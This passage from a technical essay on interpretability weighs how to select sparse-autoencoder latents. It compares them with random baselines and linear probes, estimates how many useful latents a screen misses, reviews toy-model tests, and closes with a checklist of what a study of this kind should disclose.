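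The table gives their headline comparison, for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Measure | Best partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE | Random part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: accuracy at predicting from a description whether a latent fires | 0.87 | 0.90 | Decoder, limited movement |
| Probing: accuracy at recognising a concept from the best single latent | 0.69 | 0.72 | Decoder, fixed |
| Causal editing: success at changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 | Decoder, limited movement |

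(The detailed results give 0.88 for the first figure.) In the editing test, the experimenter copies latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Ideally, the model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

The gaps are small, but the table favors the random baselines by reporting the best of several for each measure. The decoder with limited movement scored only 0.66 on probing, and the fixed decoder used for the probing figure scored only 0.55 on editing. Across two models, three layers and two SAE types, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, with three seeds each.

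The "random" directions can also learn, because training may move each one until its cosine with its starting direction falls to 0.8. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, a direction that moves this far can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to its start. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start has essentially no chance of having a cosine of 0.8 or more with a given feature, but this doesn't rule out learning a good part of that feature. Their follow-up, which raises the limit to 0.95, is the better argument. The cosine with a feature at right angles to the start can then be at most 0.31, yet the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

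A natural way to use this baseline when selecting latents is to run the full screen on a partly random SAE with the same thresholds and count the survivors. If the trained SAE yields ten latents and the partly random one yields eight, passing the screen is poor evidence that training found real units, though those eight might still be usable for steering. Each SAE in the study took about 12 hours to train on one graphics card. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines, with several seeds where possible, and assessing the gap on each measure separately instead of giving a single pass or fail.

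### Simpler methods

There are also alternatives to a selected latent that need no SAE. For detection, the obvious one is a linear probe on the raw activations. For control, one can use prompting or the mean-difference direction, which is the average activation vector on the positive texts minus the average on the negative texts.

In the most thorough test, which was of detection, Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods on their 113 tasks, with plentiful data, scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. They had expected the SAE to help in the three difficult conditions, because a short list of meaningful latents leaves less room for overfitting, but it gave no consistent advantage in any of them. With plentiful data, the SAE probe beat the alternatives on 2.2 per cent of datasets.

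They also show how a weak baseline can make SAE probes look better than they are. An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's maximum over the whole text. On 60 of the datasets, such probes beat last-token probes 19.6 per cent of the time. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the raw activations a comparable method, a probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the SAE probes won only 8.7 per cent of the time.

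Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reached a similar conclusion on a more practical task in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes to detect harmful intent and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak, where the SAE probes did worse than linear probes. The latents did help the team find spurious correlations in the training data. The team then cleaned the data, which may have helped the linear probes too. Partly because of these results, the team moved effort away from SAE research.

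Samuel Marks, first author on the SHIFT study, objected in a comment that such experiments test whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on a few understandable concepts. Even a perfect SAE might not help with that. He thinks a fairer test would let a person allow or forbid individual latents, as in SHIFT. The distinction is reasonable and fits the audition stage well. But he also reports that deleting gendered words from the biographies does well on the SHIFT task, which makes the original success less impressive.

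The mean-difference direction has an exact relationship with the latents. Averaging the SAE's decomposition over each side of the contrast set gives

$$v = \bar x^{+} - \bar x^{-} = \sum_j (\bar f_j^{+} - \bar f_j^{-})\,d_j + (\bar\varepsilon^{+} - \bar\varepsilon^{-})$$

so latent $j$ accounts for a share $(\bar f_j^{+} - \bar f_j^{-})(d_j\cdot v)/\lVert v\rVert^2$ of it. The shares of all the latents and the error term add up to 1, though some may be negative. If ten survivors add up to 0.15, most of the difference between the two groups lies elsewhere, in rejected latents or in the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. This costs nothing to compute. Steering with $v$ at the same length as the latent's direction then shows whether the selection has gained anything. It may not have: on Gemma 2 2B, Che and Li's known–unknown direction did better than either single latent.

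### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting or producing known ones. They say the negative results, in which probes detect better and prompts steer better, all come from tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance. In a question such as "What makes readers click on a headline?", the concept is what the researcher wants to find out. The answer may be familiar, such as surprise, but it counts as unknown because nobody could have specified it beforehand. An SAE supplies a list of candidate concepts without the labels that a probe needs.

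Staged selection is partly a search of this kind, because the researcher knows the behaviour but not the components behind it. OpenAI's provocative latent is an example, since researchers studying models that validate users' beliefs would be unlikely to think of training a probe for outrage.

Still, SAEs need to be compared with other methods on discovery as well as on detection. Kantamneni and colleagues found the full-stop problem with a latent, then found it again by running the logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and seeing where it responded most. A probe gives only one direction, though, so it can't separate several causes as latents can. Marks mentions an auditing exercise in which searching the training data by meaning worked well. In AuditBench, where the agent had to discover a hidden behaviour, the SAE tool helped little overall. Peng and colleagues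 are probably right that SAEs have a better chance at discovery than at detection, but their argument doesn't show that SAEs outperform other methods at discovery.

It therefore makes sense to use the simplest method that works. Once a screen has identified a concept to look for, a probe trained on that concept may well detect it better than the latent does.

### How many useful latents did the screen drop?

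Stage recall is the share of the useful latents entering a stage that survive it. The recalls multiply, and no assumption of independence is needed, because each one counts only the latents that reached its stage. With recalls of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9,

$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \approx 0.50.$$

Together, the stages lose half the useful latents, although no single stage loses more than 30 per cent of those that reach it. If ten useful latents survived, about 20 entered. Improving the weakest stage helps most. Raising the fraction it keeps from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the overall fraction kept to 0.65, while making the last stage perfect raises it only to 0.56.

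These recalls are unknown until someone tests the rejects. The direct method is to draw a random sample of them and put it through all the later stages. Suppose the statistical filter rejected 60,000 latents, the researcher samples 200, and one turns out to be useful. The estimate is

$$60{,}000 \times \frac{1}{200} = 300 \text{ missed latents.}$$

The exact 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 8 to 1,650. If the screen found ten useful latents, its recall could be from under 1 per cent to 56 per cent. Finding none in 200 would still allow about 900 missed latents with one-sided 95 per cent confidence, or 1,100 at the top of a two-sided interval. To lower the limit of 900 to 100, the researcher would have to test 1,800 rejects without finding a useful one. Ablating them on 200 prompts each takes 360,000 forward passes, or two hours at 50 passes a second. Steering with them and judging the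 results would take much longer.

Even a few false hits can seriously inflate the estimate of missed latents. If the later stages pass one useless latent in a hundred by chance, a sample of 200 rejects will contain about two false hits, which would scale up to an estimate of 600 missed latents. Each hit therefore needs a second test on new prompts. The judge should see the sampled rejects mixed in with the survivors, without knowing which are which.

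A simple random sample of the rejects is better for estimating how many useful latents were missed. Sampling mostly from the near misses, where useful latents are probably more common, finds more to add to the shortlist but gives a poor estimate of the total. Suppose 5,000 rejects were close to the threshold and 55,000 were not, and the researcher draws 150 from the near group and 50 from the far one. Three hits in the near group imply about 100 missed latents there, but even with no hits in the far group, it could still contain as many as about 3,200.

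Comparing two different filters can also give an estimate of how many useful latents were missed, without checking any rejects. Suppose one filter ranks by activation and the other by gradient, and they find 12 and 10 useful latents, with 6 on both lists. If the filters work independently, the total is about $12 \times 10 / 6 = 20$. The two lists contain 16 different latents, so about four are missing from both. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in the next. The filters are unlikely to be independent, because a strong latent will probably rank high on both, so the true number missed is probably higher.

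All of these estimates share the limits of the final test. For example, a latent with a perfect substitute will fail single ablation whether it comes from the shortlist or the rejects, so the audit will count it as useless in either case.

### Tests with known answers

In a small artificial model, the researcher chooses the features, so nobody has to estimate how many were missed. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a model to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions, and the model kept 22 of them. Bal then trained two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each, a good one with 4 active latents and a deliberately degraded one with 13. For each of the 22 features, Bal selected the latent whose decoder direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to the feature, then presented that feature alone 500 times to see whether the latent fired.

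In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents (77 per cent) never fired, compared with 2 of 22 (9 per cent) in the good one.

The abstract describes the 77 per cent as a share of the features that passed the usual test for a match, a cosine of at least 0.90, but the detailed results identify only one of the 17 as passing. Bal's own figures for that kind of SAE imply that about 11 per cent of the 22 features passed, which is two or three. So the 17 were counted by their best-matching latents, and most of those matches were poor. When he retrained both SAEs with a stricter procedure for reproducibility, 18 features in the degraded SAE passed the test and 3 of their latents never fired (17 per cent). The good SAE again had 2 of 22 that never fired. The degraded SAE's figure depends heavily on the training run, and there was one run per SAE.

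The two failures in the good SAE occurred despite cosines above 0.999. The model had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.9998 in one case. The SAE learned one latent for the shared axis, and because latent activations can't be negative, it fired for only one feature of the pair. With the sign ignored, it looked like a perfect match for both. Subtracting the latent's direction still produced the other feature very precisely, so the latent was excellent for steering towards that feature even though it couldn't detect it. Checking the sign, and whether the latent fires at all on texts with the feature, takes one pass over the data and catches every case of this kind.

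Korznikov and colleagues used a larger artificial dataset to measure how many features SAEs fail to learn, a loss that occurs before any screening. The dataset combined 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, in 100 dimensions. They trained four types of SAE on it, and all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. Stage recall omits this loss because it is calculated only from latents that exist.

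Toy results can show that a failure is possible and how it arises, but not how often it occurs in a large model, where features depend on one another, information moves between tokens, and later layers can compensate for an edit. Opposite pairs may be common in Bal's model only because it packs 22 features into 8 dimensions. Even the ranking of methods may be different in a large model. When all the artificial features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while the closely related BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. On Gemma's real activations, partly random TopK SAEs were about as competitive with the trained TopK SAE as partly random SAEs of other types were with their trained versions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's earlier advantage to the artificial setup.

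Bal also tried his test on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with 16 prompts each. The true feature directions in a real model are unknown, so he estimated them from mean differences and lowered the threshold to a cosine of 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and one of their latents never fired. The resulting rate of 14 per cent has a 95 per cent interval from under 1 to 58 per cent, which is too wide to confirm or contradict the toy rates. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It could be a real latent with a broad role, or the matches could reflect how crude a direction estimated from 16 prompts is.

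### What to disclose

A reader can judge a selection only if its report includes the following:

- The model, layer and SAE, with its width and seed, and the exact edit used for ablation and steering, including the token positions.
- The source of the contrast set, how the researcher split it, and which part served for each choice.
- The number of latents before and after every stage, with the threshold, and whether it was a test or just a limit on how many to keep.
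- Everything the researcher tried and dropped, such as other scores, layers, SAEs and steering strengths, and any rule that changed after the results were in.
- Each survivor's effect on the discovery data next to its effect on fresh and reworded data, with the number of prompts.
- The random controls, how they were matched, and how many of them passed the same tests.
- The result on a second SAE, with the base rate of agreement for ordinary latents.
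- The result of the best simple method, given the same data and a comparable amount of tuning.
- The number of rejects tested, the number of hits and the interval for the total missed, along with a count of the latents that never fired and so never had a test.
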